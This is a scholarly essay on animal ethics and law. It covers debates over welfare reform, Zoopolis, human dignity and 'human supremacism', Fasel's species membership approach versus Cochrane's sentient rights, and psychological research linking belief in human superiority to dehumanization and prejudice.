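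Nozick also thought the mixed view gave animals too little. It forbids the slight discomfort in the last row of the table, and he wonders whether it would even forbid punishing people for cruelty, since punishment harms a person for an animal's sake. It would allow humans to sacrifice animals almost every time if they always gained enormously from doing so. Its utilitarian rule would also allow any amount of suffering for a large enough benefit, whereas *Translating Ethical Principles into Law, Regulations and Workable Animal Welfare Practices* suggests that intense, unremitting pain or terror could never be justified.

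Another problem is painless killing. Nozick rejects Leslie Stephen's defence that pigs owe their lives to the demand for bacon. He imagines a couple who have an extra child in order to kill it at the age of three, and argue that three years of life are better than none. Once the child exists, he says, it has claims even against the people who created it for that purpose. Animals may have such claims too, though perhaps weaker ones. Woollard reaches a similar position by arguing that at least some animals' bodies belong to them, so a slightly better overall outcome is not enough to justify harming them.

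Most people also seem to think that harming an animal can be wrong even when it reduces the total harm, as Caviola and colleagues found. They describe an earlier experiment by Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets, in which participants believed that five mice in a cage were about to get a painful electric shock, and that pressing a button would send it to a single mouse in another cage. About 84% pressed it. This doesn't show that people treat mice as utilitarianism recommends, because many people would also divert a runaway trolley from five humans to one, but would refuse to push a man in front of it to save the five.

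Nozick's mixed view ranks people above animals, but animals would be protected at least as well without that ranking. Giving animals the same rights as people would protect them more. Taking away people's special rights would leave the rule about animals unchanged, and would allow some burdens to be placed on people for animals' benefit.

### Whether welfare reform entrenches use

People who believe humans may not use animals still disagree about whether to support better conditions in the meantime. Francione opposes campaigns for welfare reform. His main argument is that animals are property and protecting their interests costs their owners money, so owners and lawmakers protect those interests mostly when doing so pays. For example, many countries require slaughterhouses to stun large animals before killing them, but stunning also helps the business because conscious animals can injure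 workers and damage the carcass. Campaigners who want chickens killed with gas also argue that it saves producers money. Francione concludes that welfare standards require roughly what a well-informed owner would do without any law.

He also complains, in Abolitionist Approach's *Killing Animals and Making Animals Suffer* (2011), that animal organisations endorse labels for "happy" meat and free-range eggs. He thinks this reassures people who might otherwise have stopped buying animal products.

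The European Union's ban on conventional battery cages is a good test of the property argument. Francione stresses that producers had 12 years to comply and could switch to "enriched" cages, which even conservative welfare groups consider little better. These facts support his claim that the gains were small, but they weaken his claim that reform follows efficiency, since producers would hardly have needed a ban, or 12 years, to make a change that saved them money.

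An Israeli case suggests that welfare law can sometimes be used to challenge a whole practice. Campaigners wanted to end the force-feeding of geese for foie gras, and the Supreme Court ruled that the government's regulations on it conflicted with the country's animal welfare law. Zanghellini cites the ruling as an example of what courts can do with welfare laws. He blames much of these laws' failure on poor enforcement and underfunded agencies, and thinks that anyone who hopes to win legal rights for animals should not lose hope of winning stronger welfare laws.

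British figures are less encouraging about enforcement. The UK Government (2010) reported that courts convicted 896 people of causing unnecessary suffering in 2009, compared with 843 in 2005, before the new Act. The Act also created a duty to provide for an animal's needs, and courts convicted 103 people of breaching that duty in 2009. But these figures count only successful prosecutions, so they can't show whether animals were better off.

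The argument about consumers is also hard to test. If a reform reduces each hen's suffering from 10 units to 8, total suffering falls unless the reform also leads farmers to keep at least 25% more hens. Francione gives no evidence of an effect that large, or that people who buy free-range eggs would otherwise buy none. Sue Donaldson and Will Kymlicka, two Canadian philosophers, pointed out in 2011 that world meat consumption had tripled since 1980 despite decades of reform. But population and incomes also grew, and nobody knows whether consumption would have grown less if campaigners had demanded abolition instead.

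Ingrid Newkirk of People for the Ethical Treatment of Animals sees no good reason for abolitionists to oppose a law requiring hauliers to give cattle water on long journeys. Someone who wants a political prisoner released can also demand that the guards give him water. Francione could answer that the same person wouldn't certify the prison as humane. That is a fair objection to humane labels, but not to laws requiring water. The evidence so far supports gradual reform as a way to reduce some suffering, but it doesn't show that reform will lead to abolition.

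### Duties to members of a shared society

Rules against harm leave out much of what people might owe to animals. Donaldson and Kymlicka try to fill this gap in their 2011 book *Zoopolis*. As Grandjean explains in *Political Animals?*, they give every sentient animal basic rights not to be killed, owned, imprisoned or used in experiments. They then add duties that depend on how a group of animals relates to human society.

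| Animals | Political position | Main additional duties |
|---|---|---|
| Domesticated, such as dogs and chickens | Citizens | Protect them from predators, disease and accidents, let them share public spaces, and represent their interests in politics |
| Wild animals living apart from people | Sovereign communities | Stop taking over their land, and limit pollution and other damage |
| Wild animals living among people, such as sparrows and squirrels | Denizens, or residents who are not citizens | Let them stay and take account of them, without having to protect them from predators |

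This scheme does not depend on anyone having higher or lower worth. Donaldson and Kymlicka, like Clare Palmer, base people's extra duties to domesticated animals on domestication itself. But they disagree with abolitionists who would let domesticated species die out, because they think sterilising all these animals would add a new injustice to that of domestication. In their view, people could go on living with domesticated animals, and could use some of their products if this were compatible with the animals' full membership.

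Citizenship normally includes taking part in politics. Donaldson and Kymlicka argue that people with intellectual disabilities can take part with help from others who understand what they want. Dogs also show preferences, about food, games and walks, and an official body could speak for them. Grandjean objects that citizens must also answer for what they do, and animals can't. He asks whether a cat that catches a mouse should count as a criminal, since Donaldson and Kymlicka say that cats have no right to food that involves killing other animals. They could answer that the cat should be treated like a small child, by preventing the harm without blaming anyone. Grandjean allows for citizens whose sense of responsibility is still developing, which covers children but not those severely disabled adults who are citizens and will never develop one.

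He also doubts that the three groups are distinct enough to carry different rights. A moose may fall into a swimming pool, and it is unclear whether ants are wild animals or denizens. If bed bugs are denizens like sparrows, people would seem to owe them a home. Donaldson and Kymlicka could exclude bed bugs if bed bugs feel nothing, but they couldn't exclude rats for that reason.

Bauböck, in *Can Human and Non-human Animals be Political Equals?*, accepts that animals may be people's moral equals but denies that they can be political equals, because citizens make laws together. Humans and animals might share decisions on a small farm sanctuary, where a keeper can see which field the cows prefer, but cows can't help decide national laws, including the ones that govern the sanctuary. He thinks the status of denizen suits many animals better, although it would be unjust to confine human residents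 to it permanently.

His objection leaves most of the proposed duties in place. A cow can have a claim to shelter and veterinary care without being a citizen who shares in making the law. Her keeper's responsibility for her dependence can explain that claim.

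## Whether equal human rights need animals to rank lower

Some people who care about animals hesitate to call them equals because they fear for the weakest humans. Regimes that enslaved or murdered a group of people have often first compared them to animals. If the line between humans and animals loses its moral importance, officials may find it easier to treat refugees, prisoners or disabled people like animals. A second, theoretical worry is that without a rank all humans share, people with less ability could have weaker rights.

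### Human rights as a high rank

The French Catholic philosopher Jacques Maritain helped develop the ideas behind the 1948 Universal Declaration of Human Rights. In *Rethinking Human Rights for a More-Than-Human World*, Kymlicka (2024) writes that Maritain wanted human rights to mark "the radical distinction between persons and all other beings". Maritain believed that only humans have immortal souls and that God made animals to serve them.

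George Kateb, a political theorist at Princeton, gave a secular version in his book *Human Dignity* (2011). He bases human rights on two propositions: all individuals are equal, and no other species is equal to humanity. He thinks humans are partly separate from nature, as their great achievements show, and that only they can record, understand and appreciate it. He thinks this gives them a duty to protect nature, and he condemns cruelty to animals.

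Morris's doctoral thesis, *Human Dignity* (2020), is sympathetic to Kateb but finds a gap in his argument. Kateb says that people too disabled to function still have dignity because they remain human. But a man who can't speak or recognise anyone has no great achievements and keeps no record of nature. Kateb adds that people show human uniqueness just by leading ordinary lives. Morris objects that the achievements are then no longer great.

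The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron describes dignity as a high rank that only aristocrats once had and every human now has. In his account, a state that respects dignity may force people to do things, but they are not "herded like cattle, broken like horses, beaten like dumb animals".

Waldron's comparison with aristocrats doesn't depend on his comparison with animals. If a law forbids courts to flog noblemen and parliament extends it to everyone, commoners gain the same protection as noblemen. That protection is no weaker for covering everyone, and it would be no weaker if parliament also banned flogging horses.

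Kateb's two propositions are also independent. In a feudal society, every nobleman ranks above every peasant, but a duke still ranks above a baron. In the same way, all humans could rank above all animals while some humans ranked above others. Defenders of dignity therefore need another basis for human equality, and once they have one, ranking animals lower adds nothing to the theory of human equality. Ranking animals lower might still be useful in practice if it makes people less likely to mistreat one another.

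### Kymlicka's case against human supremacism

Will Kymlicka, co-author of *Zoopolis*, thinks that ranking animals lower doesn't help in practice either. In *Human rights without human supremacism* (2017), he calls defending human rights at animals' expense "philosophically suspect and politically self-defeating." He uses "supremacism" to mean wanting to protect humans in a way that also raises them above animals and denies animals the same protection.

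His philosophical argument is that theorists have defended human rights without ranking humans above animals. By the 1980s, critics had attacked all the familiar arguments for that ranking. Henry Shue in 1980 and James Nickel in 1987 built theories of human rights on simpler premises. They argued that people have basic interests, such as security and enough to eat, and that institutions have a duty to protect these interests from predictable threats. Later writers appealed to vulnerability, to people's capabilities or to their need for care. None of these ideas depends on how humans rank. Nickel noted that animals might have rights too, and he didn't regard this as an objection to his theory.

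Kymlicka gives the example of someone who terrorises a cow with a cattle prod, which harms her interests and exploits her vulnerability. If these are the reasons people have a right not to be terrorised, the cow seems to have that right too. He suspects that some recent writers prefer to talk about dignity partly because it is harder to apply to cows. He says Kateb openly uses dignity to resist the view that humans are just another animal species.

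These theories show that human rights can have a basis other than rank, but they don't remove the worry about equality, because some humans have stronger interests than others. Kymlicka thinks theories of dignity do worse. He complains, in passages that Morris quotes, that Kateb puts "functioning human beings at the center" and that Waldron's account of dignity relies on capacities such as self-control. That leaves the rights of small children and severely disabled people insecure. The criticism is fair if dignity depends on these capacities, but not if every human has dignity regardless of them.

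Kymlicka's political argument is about people who use the ranking of humans above animals as a tool, whether or not they believe in it. The American civil rights movement often appealed to a sharp line between humans and animals. Some Indigenous groups do the same in legal campaigns, even though their own traditions treat animals as kin. They aim to prevent dehumanization, which tends to mean seeing people as lacking guilt, curiosity or self-restraint, so that only force seems able to govern them. It seldom involves denying that they are biologically human.

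Kymlicka argues that a sharp line between humans and animals makes dehumanization worse, and cites experiments in which reading about human superiority increased prejudice against other groups. If the experiments are wrong, his political argument is much weaker, but his philosophical argument is unaffected. Even without the experiments, there is reason to doubt that equal human rights require ranking animals lower. Calling people vermin is dangerous largely because most people think it acceptable to kill vermin. The worse a society treats animals, the more harm a group risks when others compare it to animals.

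### Morris's reply

Morris thinks Kymlicka is unfair to Kateb. The word "supremacist" calls to mind the Ku Klux Klan, and Morris complains that Kymlicka never defines it or distinguishes it from human exceptionalism, the ordinary belief that humans are special. If everyone who puts humans first is a supremacist, he says, so are American Red Cross volunteers. He is right that the word is inflammatory. But Kymlicka's meaning is fairly clear, and it doesn't cover those volunteers, who help humans without insisting that nobody help animals.

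Morris also doubts that anyone can praise human dignity without ranking animals lower. The philosopher Adam Etinson suggested that talk of human dignity is only about the dignity humans have, and needn't assume anything about other animals. Morris replaces "humans" with "white people" and "other animals" with "other races", and the claim then sounds like white supremacy. But this substitution is an unreliable test. A charter of children's rights says what people owe to children, and nobody infers from it that adults matter less. A charter of white people's rights would be suspicious because white people have no special needs to explain it. Human rights lawyers have an ordinary reason to write about humans, since humans are their clients.

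Morris's most powerful example is Saddam Salah al-Rawi, whom American soldiers abused in Abu Ghraib prison in Iraq. Al-Rawi said they had treated him like an animal and stolen his dignity. Morris thinks no other word conveys what al-Rawi lost as well as "dignity" does. He may be right, but it doesn't follow that animals deserve such treatment. A soldier who tormented a dog in the same way would wrong the dog. Al-Rawi also suffered a humiliation that a dog could not, because he understood what the soldiers meant by the abuse. His interests therefore explain why it was worse for him, without assuming that humans rank above animals.

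Morris adds that Kymlicka chose his psychological evidence selectively. Morris himself thinks that humans have dignity because they are human, not because of any trait, and that philosophers should accept this even though it is circular. But if he is right, human dignity doesn't depend on animals lacking some trait that humans have.

### Fasel's aristocrats and meritocrats

Raffael Fasel, a legal scholar at Cambridge, looks for a way to give animals legal rights that would also satisfy people who fear for human equality. His book *More Equal Than Others* (2024) contrasts two conceptions of basic rights, which Fasel (2026), in *A Defence of the Species Membership Approach*, summarises:

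- On the aristocratic conception, all humans have equal rights because they belong to the human species, and no other animal has them.
- On the meritocratic conception, individuals have rights because of their own capacities and interests, and those with more developed capacities have more or stronger rights.

The aristocratic conception protects every human but excludes animals with similar interests. The meritocratic conception can include those animals but threatens equality among humans.

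Fasel traces the conflict to a dispute in eighteenth-century France. The naturalist Jean-Claude Delamétherie believed in a continuum between humans and animals, and also among humans. Jean-Baptiste Salaville defended human equality but cared almost nothing for animals. Phillips, in *Escaping Species Hierarchy*, remarks that neither was much of an egalitarian, since as far as she knows neither defended equal rights for women or the poor, or particularly criticised slavery. Salaville's high view of humanity therefore did little for many humans. Fasel uses the name "Salaville's Challenge" for the problem of giving animals basic rights without undermining human equality.

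Fasel answers with the Species Membership Approach, under which lawmakers would choose which species receive rights based on what their members are typically like, then give every member of a species the same rights. A brain-damaged chimpanzee would have the same rights as other chimpanzees, just as a brain-damaged human has the same rights as other humans. Kagan's poetry-writing retriever would have only the rights of a dog. Lawmakers would choose species by merit (the relevant capacities and interests) and feasibility (how easily a society could grant the rights). Great apes do well on both. Octopuses may too, because they have complex interests and few people have a stake in exploiting them.

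Fasel presents this as a practical compromise, not a theory of what animals deserve. In *Legal Pragmatism for Animals*, Sutherland (2026) objects that Fasel's book turns to legal pragmatism too abruptly, and that great apes are a poor test because dozens of philosophers already support rights for them. He also asks why protections for whole groups should survive if public attitudes change. This is a serious question for Fasel, who can tell a hostile legislature only that equal protection by species works well, although a better philosophical theory wouldn't force the legislature to respect it either.

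### Cochrane's sentient rights

Alasdair Cochrane, in *In defence of sentient rights* (2026), thinks that Fasel has chosen the wrong group. He argues that every sentient individual has equal moral value and basic rights, which protect interests such as staying alive and not suffering. He accepts that the law must work with groups, but considers species no more important morally than eye colour. Fasel says his approach spares judges from testing each individual, but Cochrane replies that a law could list the kinds of animals that count as sentient, as animal welfare laws already do.

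One of Fasel's objections is that humans would sometimes lose to animals. Cochrane accepts this and calls it a virtue of his view. He points out that laws already restrict people for animals' benefit. Americans may not kill members of certain endangered species, Britain banned bear-baiting in 1835, and a Nepalese case in 2016 limited religious sacrifice. He treats sentient rights as an ideal for judging reforms and doesn't propose to enact them all at once.

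His examples show that people accept losing a form of entertainment or a freedom, which is much less than losing a life. In a 2025 blog post also called *More Equal Than Others*, Fasel gives a harder case, where a mentally complex animal's right to life conflicts with that of a human with a less complex mind. Fasel says the animal's right would prevail on Cochrane's view, and few supporters of human rights would accept that.

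Fasel also objects that Cochrane gives no basic rights to humans who have permanently lost consciousness. Cochrane replies that there are very few of them. He compares most people in comas to people who are asleep, because they may recover, and brain scans suggest that some patients diagnosed as permanently vegetative are still aware. He thinks people who really have lost consciousness for good no longer have any interest in how their lives go, though their families' interests and wider social values would still limit what anyone may do to them. He adds that society already accepts that they can't exercise many rights, such as free speech. That point is weak, because a right not to have one's body used for experiments can protect people who can't do anything to exercise it.

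The table shows who would have basic rights on each approach. The meritocratic column assumes that the test is moral agency.

| | Aristocratic | Meritocratic | Species membership | Sentient rights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newborn baby | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Permanently unconscious adult | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Chimpanzee | No | Probably not | If lawmakers include great apes | Yes |
| Hen | No | No | If lawmakers include hens | Yes |

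Cochrane's view fails Salaville's Challenge if the challenge requires equal rights for every living human. He can answer that this requirement is mistaken. If belonging to the human species were enough for full rights, he says, a human embryo would have them, while an animal with a rich life might have none.

### Whether sentience comes in degrees

A deeper objection is that sentience may not make even conscious beings equal, because it may come in degrees. Fasel compares it to a dimmer switch. A gorilla's experiences are probably richer than a goldfish's, so if rights come from sentience, the gorilla should perhaps have weightier rights. Humans with more intense experiences should then have weightier rights than other humans, which resembles Kagan's problem of normal variation.

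Cochrane, in a 2025 blog post with the same title as his article, answers that sentience is like a light with a dimmer, which is still either on or off. He accepts that individuals have different kinds of experience and that their interests differ in strength, so a gorilla that can plan ahead may have a stronger interest in staying alive than a goldfish does. But he argues that each of them either has a stake in its own life or doesn't. Fasel replies that it is still an open question whether sentience is all-or-nothing. Cochrane could stipulate that the law will treat it that way, but Fasel thinks he would then be doing much the same as the Species Membership Approach.

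Cochrane has a second answer in case sentience does come in degrees. It uses John Rawls's idea of a range property, which things have equally as long as they fall within a certain range. Rawls gave the example of points inside a circle, which are all equally inside even though some are closer to the centre. In the same way, all individuals whose sentience reaches a certain threshold have equal status, however far above it they are. Individuals below the threshold don't share that status.

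Rawls used this idea to explain human equality, with moral personality as the range property. Philosophers who do this have to say where the threshold lies and why differences above it don't matter. The threshold is hard to set because moral personality combines many abilities, including empathy, moral reasoning and a sense of oneself over time, and philosophers must decide which of these someone needs and how much of each. Cochrane thinks a threshold for sentience is easier to set because sentience is a single capacity. He suggests the threshold could require interests of a certain kind, strength or duration.

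That suggestion can be criticized as arbitrary, just as Regan's sharp line can. A better threshold is any good or bad experience at all (*s* above zero), because nothing is at stake for anyone below it. It may be unclear whether insects or fetuses reach this threshold, but that doesn't make two conscious adults unequal.

It is harder to explain why differences above the threshold don't matter. Cochrane argues that a feature can give someone status even if having more of it doesn't give them more status. He quotes the philosopher George Sher, who says that a semi-conscious person has "no less complete a subjectivity" than a genius. Someone who believes in degrees of status could reply that this only restates Cochrane's conclusion.

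Cochrane could strengthen his answer by pointing out that the intensity of experience already affects the size of an interest. Suppose the same burn causes 10 units of pain to one woman and 8 to another, who feels things less intensely. Equal consideration gives the first woman's pain more weight. Also giving the second woman a status of 0.8 would reduce the weight of her pain to 6.4 and so count her lower intensity twice, which is the double counting that critics find in Kagan's view.

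Cochrane therefore has the stronger argument in the dispute over degrees of sentience. Fasel may well be right that sentience varies, but he would also have to show that this variation changes what a given amount of pain or pleasure is worth. Fasel still doubts that theories like Cochrane's will satisfy many supporters of human rights, and he could be right about what people will accept even if Cochrane's argument is sound.

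Even if Cochrane wins this dispute, equal weight for equal interests doesn't give supporters of human rights everything they want, because they also want each person's right to life to be equally strong. If the strength of the right depends on how much someone would lose by dying, a severely impaired woman may have a weaker right than other people. If every sentient being has an equally strong right to life, their rights give a rescuer no more reason to save a gorilla than a goldfish. Cochrane could say the right is equally strong only among humans, but he would then need a reason to treat humans as a special group.

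### Whether rights by species restore a hierarchy

Fasel's approach treats humans as a group but also divides other animals into groups. Phillips, a political theorist at the London School of Economics, asks whether this creates a new hierarchy. Some species might get rights to life, liberty and bodily integrity, and others only one of these. Humans would make these decisions, which already puts them in a position of power. She also asks whether humans would always win when rights conflict, as when a tiger's liberty threatens the lives of Indian villagers.

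Fasel replies that giving beings different rights need not rank them. Suppose a society gives chickens a right to family life but gives tigers no such right, because tigers are solitary and meet only to mate. The tigers lose nothing they have an interest in, so they don't rank below the chickens. Children and adults have different rights too. Singer uses the same reasoning about votes for dogs, and it works whenever the difference in rights follows a difference in interests.

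Under the feasibility criterion, this connection no longer holds. Pigs and hens have a strong interest in not being confined, but farmers profit from confining them, so lawmakers would find it harder to give rights to them than to chimpanzees. Cochrane worries that the approach would favour animals people already like and leave out those that suffer most. Fasel shares the concern, but thinks that prejudice against farm animals may come from how people use them, not from their species. Even if he is right, a hen would still have to wait for rights until people had less to gain from using her. Cochrane also expects gradual reform, so the first laws under his approach might protect the same animals. But he could say that the hen already has a moral right, even if it isn't legally recognised.

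According to Fasel, the legal scholar Maneesha Deckha makes a related charge, that his approach reflects a human-first mindset that reinforces existing privileges. He answers that the general theory doesn't put humans first, and that he only discusses how human rights could have temporary priority. He is right that lawmakers could adopt his approach without that priority. But he also offers the priority to reassure people who fear for human rights, and they may never agree to give it up, so a temporary priority needs some condition for ending it.

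### Equality without conditions

Phillips says that all humans should be treated as equals because they belong to the same species, "nothing more, nothing less". She thinks that any qualifying trait, even moral agency or human dignity, sets a condition that someone may be said to fail. People who denied equality to women, the poor and colonised peoples often said that these groups lacked reason or couldn't become civilised.

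She also separates equality from rights. Animals may have rights to life, liberty and bodily integrity, but she doesn't think equality is the right principle for them. Humans have repeatedly rejected hierarchy and demanded to be equals, and no other animal does this. Insisting on equality between predators and their prey would make little sense. Fasel replies that human rights law almost always treats dignity, equality and rights as inseparable, as in the preamble of the UN Charter. This describes the law fairly, but it doesn't show that the three can't be separated.

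Phillips's point about predators shows only that animals can't treat one another as equals. Humans could still give a zebra's pain the same weight as their own. Belonging to the human species is also a condition for equality, though every human meets it, and critics of speciesism will ask why it should matter.

Part of the answer may lie in her remark that humans demand equality. A court that tested a woman's intelligence before deciding how much her life was worth would insult her, whatever the result, and would frighten everyone who expected to do badly. Cochrane mentions a similar worry, from the political philosopher Ian Carter, that measuring people's capacities is invasive. Humans therefore have a reason to give one another equal rights without testing anyone. A hen has no interest in avoiding such a test, so this reason doesn't extend to hens, but it doesn't imply that a hen's pain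 counts for less. The reason also supports including a woman who is too impaired to mind being tested, because a law that excluded her would need officials to test people to find out who she was.

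## Whether belief in human superiority causes exploitation

The experiments behind Kymlicka's political argument test whether belief in human superiority makes people more prejudiced against one another. Critics of this belief can also argue that people would exploit animals less on farms and in laboratories if they gave it up, but psychologists have tested that claim much less.

### The interspecies model of prejudice

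Kimberly Costello and Gordon Hodson, psychologists at Brock University, developed the interspecies model of prejudice. According to the model, people who believe that humans are distinct from and superior to animals are more likely to dehumanize other groups, which makes them more prejudiced against those groups. Hodson and Dhont (2023) explain in *An integrated psychology of (animalistic) dehumanization requires a focus on human-animal relations* that comparing people to animals would not be an insult if people did not already look down on animals.

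Costello and Hodson (2010), in *Exploring the roots of dehumanization*, first tested the model on 70 university students. Those who believed more strongly in human superiority were more prejudiced against immigrants, with a correlation of .43 on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no relationship. They also attributed fewer "uniquely human" emotions and character traits to immigrants, a common measure of subtle dehumanization.

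Costello (2012), in *Determinants and Consequences of Dehumanization*, repeated the test with 139 students, mostly white and mostly women. The students rated their agreement with statements such as "Humans are superior to animals" from 1 to 7, answered questions about racism, and rated how much various emotions apply to Black people and to white people. For uniquely human emotions such as hope and guilt, they gave white people an average of 3.79 and Black people 3.55. For emotions that people think animals share, such as happiness and fear, the averages were almost the same. Belief in human superiority correlated with racism at .26. When Costello controlled for dehumanization, the link was no longer statistically significant, as the model predicts.

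The same data also fit a version of the model in which dehumanization comes first and strengthens belief in human superiority. Costello prefers the original order because other samples conflicted with this version and because some experiments changed people's view of animals first. Her measure of dehumanization used only the ratings of Black people, so a student who thought that nobody feels much hope or guilt would have counted as dehumanizing Black people. The average student scored only 2.92 out of 7 on belief in human superiority, so the study mostly compared people who rejected the belief strongly with people who rejected it mildly. It may provide little evidence about people who firmly hold the belief.

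Costello asked white children aged six to ten to place a picture of humans and a picture of animals on a board, closer together the more alike they thought humans and animals were. The children also sorted cards naming emotions and traits into boxes for a Black child and a white child. In a pilot study of 20 children, those who put the pictures further apart were more prejudiced against the Black child (a correlation of .45). The correlation was .48 in a second study of 53 children, and .46 among the 53 parents who took part with them. But a child can think that humans and animals are very different without thinking that humans matter more. For the second study, Costello added a vertical board on which the children showed how far above animals they thought humans were.

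Costello combined six samples, totaling 518 participants, and reported an average correlation of .34 between belief in the human-animal divide and prejudice. At that size, differences in one attitude account for about 12% of the variation in the other. The largest sample, of 183 people, had the weakest correlation, .15. All six samples came from the team that proposed the model.

### Raising animals or lowering humans

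Correlations can't show what would happen if people changed their minds about animals, so Costello and Hodson also ran an experiment. They gave each student one of four articles, which argued that:

- animals are similar to humans
- humans are similar to animals
- animals are inferior to humans
- humans are superior to animals.

Students who read that animals are similar to humans dehumanized immigrants less than the other students did. They also felt more empathy for immigrants and a stronger sense that immigrants and Canadians belong together. Students with these feelings had more favourable attitudes to immigrants. Reading that humans are similar to animals had no such benefit.

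Brock Bastian, Costello, Hodson and colleagues found the same difference in 2012. They asked participants to write about either how animals resemble humans or how humans resemble animals. Those who wrote about animals resembling humans showed more moral concern for marginalised groups of people. Hodson and Dhont report an effect size of *d* = 0.66, a difference of about two-thirds of a standard deviation between the groups' averages. Psychologists usually call 0.5 a medium effect and 0.8 a large one.

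Comparing chimpanzees to humans implies the same similarity as comparing humans to chimpanzees. The different effects of the two comparisons suggest that participants cared less about how similar humans and animals are than about whether the comparison raised animals or lowered humans. Costello suggests that thinking about their own animal nature makes it easier for people to excuse morally questionable attitudes and behaviour. If so, telling people that humans are only animals could make them harsher towards one another. However, neither experiment asked participants to accept that humans and animals have equal status. Someone who reads an article about pigs' intelligence might think better of pigs and remain as sure as Kagan is that people rank higher.

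The results with children are less encouraging for the model. In the pilot study, children watched a 15-minute video about what animals have in common with humans. They placed the two pictures an average of 20.2 centimetres apart before the video and 10.8 centimetres apart afterwards (*d* = 0.76). There was no comparison group, and the children repeated the task straight after the video, so some may have given the answer they thought the researcher wanted. In the second study, which had a comparison group, the video again made children see humans and animals as closer, but Hodson and Dhont report that it changed neither their dehumanization of Black children nor their prejudice. They suggest that young children may need a stronger and more concrete lesson.

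Blatant dehumanization means openly likening another group of people to animals. Zhou and Hare (2022), in *The Early Expression of Blatant Dehumanization in Children*, found it among 482 adults and 150 children aged 5 to 12. In both age groups, it was associated with support for the idea that the other group was inferior. In *Humanizing animals does not reduce blatant dehumanization by children or adults*, Zhou, Bowie and colleagues (2024) ran an experiment in which children and adults learned that animals have feelings, intentions and beliefs. Both age groups then saw animals as more similar to humans, but their blatant dehumanization of another group did not fall.

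| Experiment | What participants read, wrote or watched | Effect on attitudes to other people |
|---|---|---|
| Costello and Hodson, students | An article saying animals are similar to humans | Less subtle dehumanization of immigrants |
| Bastian and colleagues | Their own text on how animals resemble humans | More moral concern for marginalised groups (*d* = 0.66) |
| Costello, 53 children | A video on what animals share with humans | No change in subtle dehumanization or prejudice |
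| Zhou and colleagues, children and adults | A description of animals' feelings, intentions and beliefs | No change in blatant dehumanization |

Zhou and colleagues emphasized how animals resemble humans, the comparison that had worked before, so the direction of the comparison can't explain their result. They suggest that subtle and blatant dehumanization may need different remedies. That would reconcile their result with the experiment on students, but it wouldn't explain why the second study of children also found no change even though it measured subtle dehumanization.

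### A shared preference for hierarchy

Racism and belief in human superiority might occur together because they have a common cause. Psychologists call a general preference that some groups dominate others "social dominance orientation". In 2016 Kristof Dhont, Hodson and Ana Leite proposed that this preference supports both ranking some people above others and ranking people above animals. Costello's findings fit this proposal, since students with a stronger preference for dominance believed more in human superiority, and so did the children of parents with a stronger preference.

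Both explanations can be partly true, but they predict different results from changing people's minds about animals. Suppose a man who likes hierarchies becomes convinced that pigs are his equals. He should become less racist if his belief in human superiority was contributing to his racism, but he may stay as racist as before if both came from his liking for hierarchies.

In *The Moral Standing of Animals*, Caviola, Everett and Faber (2019) measured belief in the moral ranking more directly than Costello did. Their Speciesism Scale includes statements such as "Morally, animals always count for less than humans." In five studies, people's scores were stable over four weeks, and people with high scores also tended to score higher on racism, sexism, homophobia and social dominance orientation. They conclude that similar psychological mechanisms may underlie speciesism and other prejudices.

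*Re-huminization*, a thesis from Brock University, found that belief in human superiority directly predicted prejudice against animals, while its link with prejudice against immigrants was indirect, through dehumanization. People who think animals are inferior unsurprisingly have a lower opinion of them, and the finding doesn't show which attitude came first.

Hodson and Dhont also cite surveys from several countries in which people who rejected evolution were more prejudiced against racial and sexual minorities, even after the researchers controlled for political views, religiosity and education. But people can accept evolution without rejecting the hierarchy. Darwin himself wrote of "higher" and "lower" animals.

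### What dehumanization scales measure

The best-known theory of subtle dehumanization says that people deny uniquely human emotions to groups other than their own. Its supporters argue that this can't be mere dislike, because people deny other groups not only pleasant emotions such as hope but also unpleasant ones such as guilt and remorse. In *Intergroup preference, not dehumanization, explains social biases in emotion attribution*, Enock, Tipper and Over (2021) point out that guilt and remorse are unpleasant to feel but reflect well on the person who feels them. Someone who thinks criminals feel little remorse may just have a low opinion of them.

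They tested this in 13 experiments, each with 130 participants. Six of the experiments used the usual emotions and partly reproduced the earlier findings. For example, Christians thought Muslims felt uniquely human emotions, both pleasant and unpleasant, less strongly than Christians did. Six more experiments used the same groups but included unkind emotions, such as arrogance, contempt and schadenfreude, which people also consider uniquely human. Participants thought the other groups felt these more strongly than their own group did. The same pattern appeared in the last experiment, which used groups the researchers had created for the study. Participants were apparently attributing kind emotions to their own side and unkind ones to the other, without denying anyone's humanity.

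The objection seems to apply to Costello's study of 139 students, who rated hope, empathy, guilt and despair but no unkind emotions, so her "dehumanization" scores may partly measure a low opinion of Black people. If they do, it is unsurprising that they predict racism, and they can't explain how belief in human superiority leads to it. The objection is somewhat weaker against her studies of children, because the uniquely human traits on the cards used in those studies included "careless" and "disorganized".

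In *To what extent is research on infrahumanization confounded by intergroup preference?*, Bunce, Eggleston and colleagues (2025) measured how common this problem is by asking 600 people to rate 250 emotion words and then checking the words used in 152 earlier studies. In 79.6% of the studies, the uniquely human emotions were also kinder than the emotions that people think animals share. Among the studies in the ten most cited papers, the figure was 95.5%. Most of these studies therefore can't distinguish dehumanization from dislike, though this doesn't prove the theory false.

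The same problem affects research on harm. Brennan (2024), in *Attribution of undesirable character traits rather than trait based dehumanization*, found that the link between dehumanizing criminals and wanting to punish them depended on whether people attributed desirable traits to criminals, such as being cultured, and not on whether the traits were uniquely human. Vaes (2026) disagrees, citing studies in which people dehumanized targets they liked, and others in which dehumanization helped predict violence and willingness to help even after researchers controlled for dislike. If those results hold up, dislike can't be the whole explanation.

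Some philosophers and psychologists doubt that even hateful propaganda shows that people see their victims as less than human. Nazi propaganda compared Jews to rats but also called them treacherous and corrupt, which makes sense only as a description of human beings. Hodson and Dhont reply that people who dehumanize others know their victims are human, and liken them to animals because animals have fewer protections. This reply is a good defence of the idea that animals' low status makes the comparison useful, but it doesn't show that raising animals' status would make anyone less hostile, since someone who hates a group can find other insults.

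Enock and colleagues mainly criticize subtle measures of dehumanization. In all their experiments, participants also placed the other group lower than their own on a picture scale that runs from an ape-like figure to a modern human. The criticism therefore applies less to the experiment by Zhou and colleagues, which measured blatant dehumanization, than to the experiment on students. Zhou and colleagues found no benefit from raising people's view of animals.

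### When use comes first

Exploiting animals could also cause people to think less of them, as Jaquet suggested. Psychologists call the conflict between caring about animals and eating them the meat paradox. In a separate 2012 paper, Bastian and other colleagues tested whether people ease this conflict by attributing lesser mental capacities to the animals they eat. Jacobs, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting the Motivated Denial of Mind to Animals Used for Food*, repeated two of the three studies from the 2012 paper with 959 American meat-eaters.

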